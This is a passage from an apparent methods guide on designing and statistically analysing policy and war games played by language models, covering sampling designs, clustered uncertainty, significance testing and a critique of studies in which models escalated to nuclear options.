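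A control in which players attack at a fixed rate can also show how much of an effect comes from the number of players alone. Adding a third player to the security game raised the war rate from 65 to 81 per cent. Suppose each player attacks at the start with probability q, regardless of how many opponents it has. A war rate of 65 per cent between two players means that 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.65, so q is about 0.41. With three such players the rate is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent. Most of the increase could therefore come from having one more player who can end the game by attacking, without any player becoming more likely to attack. The calculation is rough because it pools four models that behave differently, but it gives a reason to run the control.

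Runs without the intervention provide a baseline and show whether there is anything to improve. If the agreement survives in 98 per cent of runs without inspectors, inspections can add at most two percentage points. Another useful comparison is an inspectorate that exists on paper but never visits anyone. If it preserves as many agreements as a working one, the players are responding to the word "inspection" rather than the risk of discovery.

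In a run with reversed payoffs, the designer keeps the story but makes players lose by cheating and gain by complying. Players who respond to incentives should now comply more. If the players cheat as often as before, they are probably following the story, and varying the gain from cheating will reveal little about how incentives work.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Five factors with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. Running each scenario with four language models and three wordings makes 2,916 combinations, or cells, and ten repeats per cell make 29,160 runs. If each run took one minute, running them one after another would take about twenty days. Comparing every cell with and without inspections doubles the number of runs.

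A large grid can be hard to complete and check, as the Greenland study shows. Adl and Williams specified 8 models × 3 languages × 4 framings × 2 versions of Russia's role × 20 repeats, or 3,840 games, but budget limits kept them from finishing. They later classified the 3,615 files in their archive and found that only 2,185 showed signs of real calls to a language model. Another 1,160 looked like the output of a mock program standing in for the models, and 270 were uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese files were clearly real, which removed the basis for one of the five hypotheses. Adl and Williams disclosed this and limited their main tests to English. But the number of observations in their English sample corresponds to all 2,572 English files, so it appears to include 317 that they had classed as mock.

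The 243-scenario grid is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of levels. It can reveal any interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, but it requires many runs. For example, it could show that inspections help only when trust is low.

In a fractional factorial design, researchers run only a carefully chosen part of the grid. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) gives an example with four factors, each at two levels coded −1 and +1. The full grid has 16 combinations, and setting the fourth factor equal to the product of the other three halves it. In a governance scenario, the factors could be the leader's advantage (A), trust (B), inspection power (C) and the gain from cheating (D), so that D = A × B × C. Multiplying both sides by A gives A × D = B × C, because A × A is always 1. Across these eight scenarios, the interaction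 between trust and inspection power therefore has the same pattern as the interaction between the leader's advantage and the gain from cheating. Researchers can't separate the two effects, however many times they repeat the eight scenarios. Statisticians call such effects aliased.

The half-grid still estimates the effect of each factor by itself, provided that interactions among three factors are negligible. Woods and Lewis report substantial evidence from physical experiments that simpler effects tend to matter more. It is an open question whether this holds for games among language models. A design with only two levels per factor also can't locate thresholds. If inspections start to work when the chance of discovery passes 0.3, testing 0.1 and 0.7 will show only that something changed between those two values.

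A Latin hypercube design suits factors that vary along a scale. To draw 20 scenarios, the researchers divide each factor's range into 20 equal intervals and use each interval exactly once, combining the intervals of different factors at random. The 20 scenarios then test 20 values of each factor, whereas a three-level grid tests only three, even with 243 scenarios. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) illustrates the method with seven runs over three factors, each of which takes seven well-spread values.

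The drawback is that any two scenarios differ in every factor, so researchers need a statistical model, with its assumptions, to separate the factors' effects. An unlucky draw makes this harder. Deng and colleagues show points clustering along a diagonal, which in a policy game could mean that the high-trust scenarios also had the best inspectors. One solution is to generate many draws and keep the one whose closest pair of points is farthest apart. To compare several language models, researchers can use the sliced designs that Woods and Lewis describe, in which each model gets its own small Latin hypercube and together these form a larger one.

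### Why the ranges decide what an average means

Formal models of the AI race make it easy to see how the chosen ranges affect the results, since researchers can calculate the result for every setting. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 AI developers who race in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent. Unsafe developers work s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, and the paper calculates how common each strategy becomes in the long run. The race game that Pham and colleagues gave to language models has a similar structure.

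When the race is short, the prize B matters far more than the income earned along the way. Over a race of W rounds, two safe developers each expect B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe ones finish faster but may lose everything, so each expects (1 − p) × sB/(2W). Safety is better for both when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is another matter, because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against a safe opponent and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer expects (1 − p) × sB/W against a safe opponent and half that against an unsafe one. Comparing the two sums shows that safety spreads only when

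p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe work becomes dominant, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, safe work spreads without regulation. Below 0.33, developers earn more as a group by taking risks, so enforcing safety lowers welfare, which the model measures as the developers' average payoff. This measure leaves out harm to people outside the race.

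The share of settings in which regulation helps depends on the range chosen for p, even when the model stays the same. The share is 44 per cent if p runs evenly from 0 to 1, 100 per cent if it runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and zero if it runs from 0 to 0.3. The length of the race matters as well. In very long races, income earned during the race outweighs the prize, and safe strategies dominate. There, Han and colleagues find conditions in which less monitoring would raise welfare. An average over short and long races would combine settings that need opposite policies.

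Varying the parameter values also leaves the structure of the model unchanged. *To regulate or not* lets any developer meet any other, whereas *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places developers in networks with unequal connections. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes two further versions, one that punishes all unsafe behaviour and one that punishes it only where there is a voluntary commitment. The first suppresses beneficial innovation under some conditions, and the second avoids this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for concentrating on arms races and winner-takes-all competition. Companies might instead share safety tests or agree to distribute very large profits, a possibility that no range of values for p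 or s would include.

### The design of the inspection study

The invented study uses a Latin hypercube of 20 scenarios over five factors. The researchers generate 1,000 candidate draws and keep the one with the best-spaced points.

| Factor | Range across the 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Leading company's head start | 0 to 20 months |
| Trust: promises the other state has kept, out of its last 20 | 1 to 20 |
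| Inspectors' chance of finding a hidden data centre, per turn | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Extra computing power from a hidden data centre | 10 to 110 per cent of the cap |
| Share of its AI budget that a state loses when caught | 0 to 40 per cent |

The same language model plays every role. Players choose from a menu for their role and may send each other messages. A program acts as referee, keeps the private ledger and shuffles the menu in every run. The prompt says that the number of turns is unknown. Countries and companies have invented names. Every scenario opens with satellite pictures of an undeclared data centre, and satellites expose any hidden centre with probability 0.05 per turn, whether or not there are inspectors. The program codes the agreement as in force after turn eight if neither state has withdrawn and no company has exceeded the cap for two turns in a row.

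The researchers play each scenario 50 times with inspections and 50 times without, so the main comparison has 20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000 runs. Whether 50 is a sensible number depends on how much the outcomes vary within and between scenarios. Each run with inspections is paired with one without that uses the same random seed for the satellites. This removes chance differences in the satellites from the comparison, though the model's replies still vary. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a study of self-governance among language models, published a matched list of random seeds along with its prompts and outcome scripts, so others can check such details.

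Each scenario has a weight of 1/20, so the result is an average over the ranges in the table. In 13 of the 20 scenarios, the inspectors' chance of finding a hidden data centre is above 0.3. If inspections work only above that level, the researchers will find a sizeable average benefit. A team that thought real inspectors could achieve 0.3 at best would have chosen a lower range and found no benefit. The researchers should therefore give a reason for each range in the registered plan and report the results for each scenario as well as the average.

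The paraphrases, the swapped country names and the control runs form a separate batch that tests whether the main result is credible. They are left out of the average because adding runs with random players or a powerless inspectorate to the 2,000 main runs would change the quantity being estimated.

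## Choosing the number of runs and calculating the uncertainty

The inspection study has 2,000 runs across 20 scenarios, but they may provide no more information than about 100 independent runs. The amount depends on how similar the runs of each scenario are, and on whether the researchers want to draw conclusions about those 20 scenarios or about others like them.

### What counts as one observation

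Two observations are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume independence, but the results of agents in the same simulation aren't independent because the agents react to each other.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) simulates societies of 30 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-6 Luna. Each agent can live alone or join a group. Members split a fixed fee, so each pays less in a larger group, but the leader can take money from members, who then have to leave at the next reorganisation. Each simulation lasts 100 rounds, with a reorganisation after every fifth round. The researchers ran five matched pairs of simulations, in which one society started as a single group under one leader and the other started with every agent independent.

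Ten simulations of 30 agents over 100 rounds give 30,000 records, one for each agent in each round. They provide only five independent pairs, because the two societies in a pair share their random draws. The records within a simulation aren't independent either. When a leader exploits ten members, all ten do badly for the same reason, leave together and make the other groups larger. Each round also depends on earlier ones, since each reorganisation starts from the groups the last one left.

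After the first five rounds, leaders exploited members 52.9 per cent of the time in the societies that began as one group and 42.2 per cent of the time in the others, but this comparison has only five pairs of societies. If the starting condition made no difference, all five pairs would still differ in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so a simple count of pairs could not reach the conventional 5 per cent threshold even if all five agreed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recognise that decisions within a simulation are not independent of one another and report their results descriptively.

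Another of their comparisons shows the effect of ignoring this. They gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 situations in which a Luna leader had chosen whether to exploit anyone new. Sol chose to exploit someone in 41.8 per cent of them, and Luna in 31.8 per cent. If the situations were statistically independent, this gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. But the gap was 16 points in the societies that began with independent agents and 2 points in those that began as one group. The difference may be due to the starting condition or to chance in how a few societies developed, and five pairs are too few to tell which.

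*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for this mistake of treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as separate units. In a policy game, the players, turns, messages and votes within a single run can all be miscounted this way.

Runs can also be dependent on each other. In the inspection study, 50 runs share the same head start, level of trust and quality of inspectors, so if one ends in collapse, the others probably collapse more often than average. Paraphrases of a briefing belong in the same group as the scenario they paraphrase. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it calculates uncertainty.

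### The interval around a share of runs

The calculation is simplest when the runs really are independent. Suppose that the agreement is still in force after 600 of the 1,000 runs with inspectors. The standard error measures how far such a share typically strays from its long-run value by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n],

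where p is the observed share and n the number of independent runs. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 63 per cent. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the long-run share. That share is a property of the simulation, namely what it would produce if it ran forever. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs.

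The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. It works badly for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. In Snow Globe's game between two doves, for example, one of 20 runs ended in armed conflict, and the formula gives an interval from −5 to 15 per cent, although a rate can't be negative. A Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, never goes below zero. Here it runs from 1 to 24 per cent, which is so wide that 20 runs reveal little about a rare outcome.

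If an outcome never occurs, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the outcome were impossible. The better approach is to ask how common the outcome could be and still be absent. With a true rate of p, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An outcome that never appears in 43 runs could still have a true rate as high as 6.7 per cent, or about one run in fifteen, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes 299 runs without an occurrence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limits and is easy to do in one's head.

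### Runs that share a scenario

When runs are grouped by scenario, the calculation also needs the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between scenarios. It ranges from 0, when the scenario makes no difference to the outcome, to 1, when every run of a scenario ends the same way and a second run adds no information.

Let σ² be the variance of a single run's outcome. Two runs of the same scenario then have a covariance of rσ², and two runs of different scenarios have none. Adding up the m runs of one scenario combines m variances with m × (m − 1) covariances, so the total has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that scenario's average. Averaging over k scenarios divides it by k again:

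variance = [σ² ÷ (k × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first bracket is the variance for independent runs. The second is the design effect, which *GYROval* credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

In the inspection study m is 50. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and 1,000 runs give about as much information as 64 independent runs. The standard error rises from 1.55 to 6.1 points, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.09 because 20 scenarios give only a rough estimate of how much scenarios differ. The interval is now 47 to 73 per cent.

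| Scenarios × runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size | Interval around 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 47 to 73 |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 52 to 68 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 55.5 to 64.5 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 57 to 63 |
| 20 × 5,000 | 100,000 | 67 | 47 to 73 |

The last row uses a hundred times as many runs as the first but barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed k ÷ r. With 20 scenarios and r = 0.3, that limit is about 67.

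Even the interval in the first row may be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that account for grouping. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. The larger multiplier corrects for some of this, but more scenarios would be better.

### Estimating the correlation

The researchers can't know r before the first run, so they have to estimate it from a pilot. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that applies directly here. The researchers first calculate pₛ, the share of runs in force for each scenario. The variance within scenarios, w, is the average of pₛ × (1 − pₛ), multiplied by m ÷ (m − 1). They then subtract w ÷ m from the variance of the shares, since some of the spread is only chance. The result is the variance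 between scenarios, b, and r is b ÷ (b + w).

In the inspection study, w is 0.168 and b is 0.072, which gives r = 0.3. The square root of b is 0.27, so the scenarios' long-run shares have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points around their average of 60 per cent. This spread is easier to judge than a correlation, and it suggests that an r of 0.3 is not unusual. For example, an agreement between trusting states with good inspectors could well survive 90 per cent of the time, and one between rivals with poor inspectors 30 per cent.

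Studies of other tasks have found higher correlations. Zhou and colleagues had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts, and the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80 per cent of the problems. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents that search for information and reason in several steps, mostly with 64 attempts per question. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it was right only 6.6 per cent of the time. The correlation may be different in policy games, since one odd message in the second turn can change the course of a run. But if r were 0.74, the median in the programming study, the 1,000 inspection runs would provide only as much information as 27 independent runs.

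These estimates assume that repeated runs of a scenario are independent of one another. Zhou and colleagues point out that this assumption would fail if a provider returned stored answers or the model changed during the study. Spreading each scenario's runs over the whole study period at least prevents any one scenario from having all its runs on an unusual day.

Miller advises against making the runs agree more by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Suppose that a player makes one yes-or-no decision, and that the probability of yes is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across scenarios. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so repeats of a scenario agree perfectly. But the variance between scenarios triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more repeats can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the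 average, because it changes how the player behaves. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average share of yes answers rises from 67 to 75 per cent at temperature zero.

### Comparing runs with and without inspections

Suppose that the agreement holds in 60 per cent of runs with inspectors and 50 per cent of runs without them. If all 2,000 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.24 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. The interval would be 6 to 14 points, so inspections would clearly help.

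The researchers can instead calculate the difference within each scenario and treat the 20 differences as the data. Suppose their standard deviation is 25 points, because inspections raise survival by 50 points in some scenarios and lower it in others. The standard error is then 25 ÷ √20 = 5.6 points, and multiplying by 2.09 gives an interval of −2 to 22 points, so the average effect could be large or zero.

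Chance within scenarios accounts for little of this variation. With 50 runs in each arm, chance gives each scenario's difference a standard deviation of about 8 points. Without this noise, the 25-point standard deviation would fall to about 24, and the interval would run from −1 to 21. The rest of the variation arises because inspections work better in some scenarios than in others, so estimating their average effect more precisely requires more scenarios.

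Comparing the arms within each scenario has already narrowed the interval considerably. Agreements that are fragile without inspectors will often be fragile with them, and subtracting one share from the other removes what they have in common. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two language models that answer the same questions, since both tend to do badly on the same ones. If the analysis of the inspector data had ignored the matching, the interval would have been about −8 to 28. If the researchers had given inspectors to ten scenarios and none to the other ten, it would have been about −16 to 36.

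Miller's formula for planning a study shows how many scenarios a reliable answer needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of d with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

k = 7.85 × (b + w ÷ m) ÷ d²

scenarios. Here b is the variance of the true differences between scenarios, w is the run-to-run variance of the two arms added together, and m is the number of runs in each arm. The inspection study has b = 0.056 and w = 0.343. To detect a difference of 10 points with 50 runs per arm, it would need about 49 scenarios and 4,900 runs. With five runs per arm, it would need about 98 scenarios but only 980 runs. With its actual 20 scenarios it can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

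### When the scenarios are a fixed list

The wide intervals apply when the 20 scenarios are meant to represent a larger set of possible ones. A conclusion can instead concern only the scenarios tested. For example, a ministry might want to prepare for three particular crises, or a laboratory might test every new model on the same list. In such cases, the differences between scenarios are part of the result, and the only random variation is between runs of the same scenario.

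Zhou and colleagues calculated intervals for their fixed list of programming problems and for new problems. The interval that pooled all the runs was typically too narrow for new problems by a factor of 2.05. It was also too wide for the fixed list by a factor of 1.96, because pooling treats lasting differences between problems as noise. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking of models were statistically indistinguishable. Mustahsan and colleagues warn against pooling repeated trials, yet the first formula they recommend for the standard error divides by the total number of trials, which is wrong both for a fixed list and for new problems.

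The inspection researchers registered a fixed list of 20 scenarios, so their main result is an average over those 20. Its interval is 6.4 to 13.6 points, close to the naive one. They can use it to claim that inspections helped on average in these scenarios with this model. The broader claim that inspections help when states race to build AI needs a wider interval, −2 to 22, because a different 20 scenarios might have given a different answer. Even the wider interval covers only scenarios within the ranges the researchers chose. It may be somewhat too wide, since a Latin hypercube spreads scenarios more evenly than random sampling would.

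How researchers assign the conditions matters as well as the correlation. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to adjust for groups depends on how researchers chose the groups and assigned the treatment. If inspectors had appeared in only ten of the scenarios, the researchers would have to treat the scenario as the unit even for a fixed list, because they would never have seen the same scenario with and without inspectors.

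The language model is usually a fixed choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and wordings as samples from a larger set, but treats models as fixed because researchers pick them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of models. A study with one model can do the same if its conclusion names the model.

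### Dividing the budget

If new scenarios take no effort to write, the best design has as many scenarios as possible with one run each. For k scenarios and a total of B runs, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average as b ÷ k + w ÷ B, where b is the variance between scenarios and w is the variance between runs of the same scenario. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, so replacing repeats with new scenarios reduces the first term without changing the second. In their example of 400 runs, where b is five times w, 100 items with four trials each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 10 items with 40 trials each.

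Scenarios do cost something, though, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give the number of repeats that makes the best use of a budget:

repeats = √[(w ÷ b) × (cost of a scenario ÷ cost of a run)].

For the share of agreements that survive with inspectors, w ÷ b is 0.168 ÷ 0.072, or 2.3. If a scenario takes as many resources as 20 runs, the best number of repeats is √(2.3 × 20), or about seven. Fifty repeats would make sense only if a scenario took as many resources as roughly 1,000 runs. For comparing the arms, the best number is slightly higher, about eight runs in each arm with the same 20-run assumption, because chance makes up a larger part of the variation in differences.

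In the inspection study, a scenario is one row of five numbers that a program inserts into a briefing, so producing 200 scenarios would take little more work than producing 20. The researchers should have used about 200 scenarios with five runs each. Scenarios commissioned from a former arms-control negotiator are more expensive, so a team using them may reasonably run each one dozens of times.

One run per scenario is still a poor choice for a first study, because b and w can't be separated without repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems. The exact number of runs per problem matters little. In their data, using five when the best number was about 16 widened the interval by only 1.3 per cent.

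The same reasoning applies to anything else that a study could vary. Messing analysed the sources of variance in a safety test in which language models rated 141 answers from other models. The choice of rating model accounted for 44 per cent of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for less than half a per cent. Going from one rating model and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent and required nine times as many ratings. Using five wordings, three rating models and eight repeats required 120 times as many ratings as the original design, but cut the standard error by only another 5 per cent. If a language model codes the outcomes of a policy game, the results could also depend heavily on which model is used, and adding a second coding model might then reduce the uncertainty more than thousands of extra runs would.

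### Why significance tests say little here

A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a discovery. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, argue that this practice makes no sense for simulations.

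White and colleagues' practical objection is that the p-value depends on the number of runs, which the researcher can raise at will. If inspections raised survival from 60.0 to 60.5 per cent, about 74,000 independent runs in each arm would make the difference statistically significant, but it would still be useless to a treaty negotiator. They cite a study of a rocky-reef model in which lobsters eat sea urchins. The study compared three assumptions about how lobsters hunt, using nearly 24,000 simulation results. The p-value was minuscule, but the study concluded from the results themselves that the assumption hardly mattered.

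White and colleagues also object that the test addresses a question whose answer is already known. The programmer gave the model different rules, so the hypothesis of exactly no difference is false from the start. This objection is weaker when language models play, because nobody wrote a rule that connects the quality of inspectors to a minister's decision, and a model might ignore a detail in its briefing altogether. But the practical objection still applies in full, because runs are just as easy to add. In *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, Troitzsch similarly concludes that the size of an effect in social simulations matters much more than its existence.

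League and Dawson, by contrast, complain that most wargames that call themselves analytic have not adequately quantified statistical significance. For games with human players, this is a fair criticism. A team that can run only six games will find a significant difference only if the effect is large, so significant differences tend to be important ones. White and colleagues make the same point about field experiments. Significance is a poorer guide to importance when a team can quickly add another thousand simulated runs, because even a very small difference can then be significant.

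It is more useful to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then compare the whole interval with it. Suppose the inspection researchers register 5 points as the smallest improvement worth the cost of inspectors. The interval for the fixed list, 6.4 to 13.6, lies entirely above that. The interval for new scenarios, −2 to 22, includes both no improvement and a large one, so the study can't establish whether inspections would be worth the cost there. To conclude that inspections make no practical difference, the researchers would need an interval that lies wholly between −5 and 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference between them. The inspection researchers could do this with two batches of runs under identical conditions. If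 their method keeps finding differences between such batches, their intervals are too narrow.

### Errors that every run shares

More runs reduce only the errors that differ from run to run. If an estimate tends towards the wrong value, its average squared error has two parts:

error² = bias² + variance.

The bias is the difference between the value the estimate approaches and the true value. Adding independent runs reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias.

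Suppose that human players in the same game would keep the agreement in 45 per cent of cases, while the language model keeps it in 60 per cent. The simulation's estimate of what people would do is then biased by 15 percentage points. With 1,000 independent runs, the typical error is √(15² + 1.55²), or 15.1 points, and with 100,000 runs it is 15.0. The extra runs narrow the confidence interval from 57–63 per cent to 59.7–60.3 per cent, but it is still centred on 60 rather than 45. With 20 runs, the interval would be about 39–81 per cent, which includes the human figure.

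*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) presents a method for choosing the number of simulated answers. The method uses survey questions that people have already answered and builds an interval for each question from the simulated answers. It chooses the largest number of simulated answers that can be used before the intervals miss the human averages too often. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on questions about American social opinion. On school mathematics questions, none of the eight models tested was worth much more than 20 pupils. These figures apply to particular models and prompts, and the method needs similar questions with known human answers. Researchers who run an AI treaty game 1,000 times have no such questions, so they can't calculate how many human players their runs are worth. The survey results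 give them reason to doubt that the number is anywhere near 1,000.

Researchers can average out some errors shared by all runs by varying their source, such as the wording of the briefing. Suppose the survival rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the study uses only one wording. With 1,000 otherwise independent runs, an interval that ignores this variation would contain the average over all wordings about 52 per cent of the time. With 10,000 runs, that falls to 19 per cent because the interval narrows around the survival rate for the one wording used. Messing similarly found, in simulations based on real evaluation data, that naive intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew. Averaging over five wordings would reduce the standard deviation due to wording from 4 points to 1.8.

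Bias in the model itself is harder to deal with. League and Dawson note that averaging over different human players removes some of their peculiarities, but every copy of a model has the same ones. They recommend comparing versions, vendors and system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives). These comparisons reveal biases that differ between models but would miss those that all the models share. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite research showing that different language models give similar answers to open-ended prompts.

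The rules of a game can also push every run in the same direction. League and Dawson had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that state an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Payne's games had produced tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations, but they differed from League and Dawson's in at least two ways. His players had set goals, and they chose from a menu of options. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know which difference mattered. They could not find out by running either game another thousand times. They propose running a single scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the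 menu separately.

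## Finding out what produced the outcomes

In the invented inspection study, the researchers run each scenario with and without inspectors and change nothing else. If the agreement survives more often with inspectors, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the inspectors caused it. The comparison then has internal validity, meaning that the supposed cause of a difference between runs did cause it.

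A survival rate of 60 per cent depends partly on the menu of options, the scoring, the role descriptions, the length of the game and the referee. Researchers have to vary these to learn how much each one contributes. Even a well-controlled difference between two sets of runs may hold for only one version of the game. For example, adding inspectors might raise the survival rate by ten percentage points under one scoring rule but have no effect under another.

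The best-known dispute about wargames between language models is over why the models in one study used nuclear weapons in nearly every simulated crisis. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the game produced that result.

### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. None of the models significantly de-escalated over the two weeks, and some occasionally chose nuclear strikes, even in a scenario that began without a crisis. The models are long out of date. The countries also had conflicting goals from the start, and Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that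 they did not sufficiently study agents without such goals.

Payne built a more detailed game two years later. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had far more troops. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

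Every turn has three phases. In the first, a model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast. In the second, it predicts the opponent's next move. In the third, it announces an intention and separately chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both players complete all three phases before either sees what the other has done. They choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The players see only verbal descriptions of the options, but the program gives each one a value between −95 and 1,000. Payne counts values of 450 and above as tactical nuclear use.

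By that measure, 95 per cent of the games included tactical nuclear use, which must mean 20 of the 21. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Even if the games were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 77 to 99 per cent. They were not independent, because the same three models and seven scenarios recur.

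It is also unclear what happened in those 20 games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gave the same figure for threats of nuclear strikes. Both readings are possible because two of the menu options above 450 are worded as threats, to target major cities and to prepare a final strike. Accidents also complicate the count, because each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the menu. A single step turns a threat against the opponent's forces into a tactical strike. Payne's totals for all-out nuclear war include two such accidents, so his totals for tactical use may also include some.

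A comparison with random play makes the 95 per cent seem less striking. Six of the 30 options have values of 450 or more, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them 20 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. Over 11 full turns, two random players would make 22 choices and have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²²) of picking one of the six at least once. The models picked these options in a smaller share of their choices than random players would. An appendix to the paper lists 28 such choices that were followed by another turn, out of about 650 choices in all. Even if both players had also picked one in the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11 per cent.

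Payne also found that the models never chose a concession. This is more remarkable when compared with random play, which would choose one 27 per cent of the time because eight of the 30 options are concessions.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation could be the scoring. Each option has a value, and after each turn the program moves territory towards the side that chose the higher-valued option, in proportion to the difference. A side that gets five points ahead wins. Concessions have negative values, so they lose more ground than doing nothing. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so no settlement can leave both better off. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but territory decides the winner. The models did not see the values,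 but they saw the territory change and could learn what moved it.

The briefings also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the players read that backing down would cause allies to defect. A player that wanted to win under these rules and briefings had little reason to concede. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a settlement that both sides prefer to continued fighting and checking whether the models choose it.

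Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline and two of six with one. In games with a deadline, whoever held more territory at the end won, so a player that was behind in the last turn had to outbid its opponent or lose. In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind in the fifteenth and final turn. It noted that it had no later turn in which to recover, chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

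Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because the games with and without deadlines used different stories. One of the deadline briefings warned of an imminent attack and stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another told the players that their government faced destruction and that they must consider all options. The mineral scenario is a better test, since its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still reached the tactical level in both of its games there. But that scenario also gave everything to the winner. Researchers would have to play the same story with and without a deadline to isolate its effect.

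The rules don't explain every outcome, because the models also differ, as Payne argues. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a serious escalation. But his games can't show whether any of these models would escalate under rules that reward restraint.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

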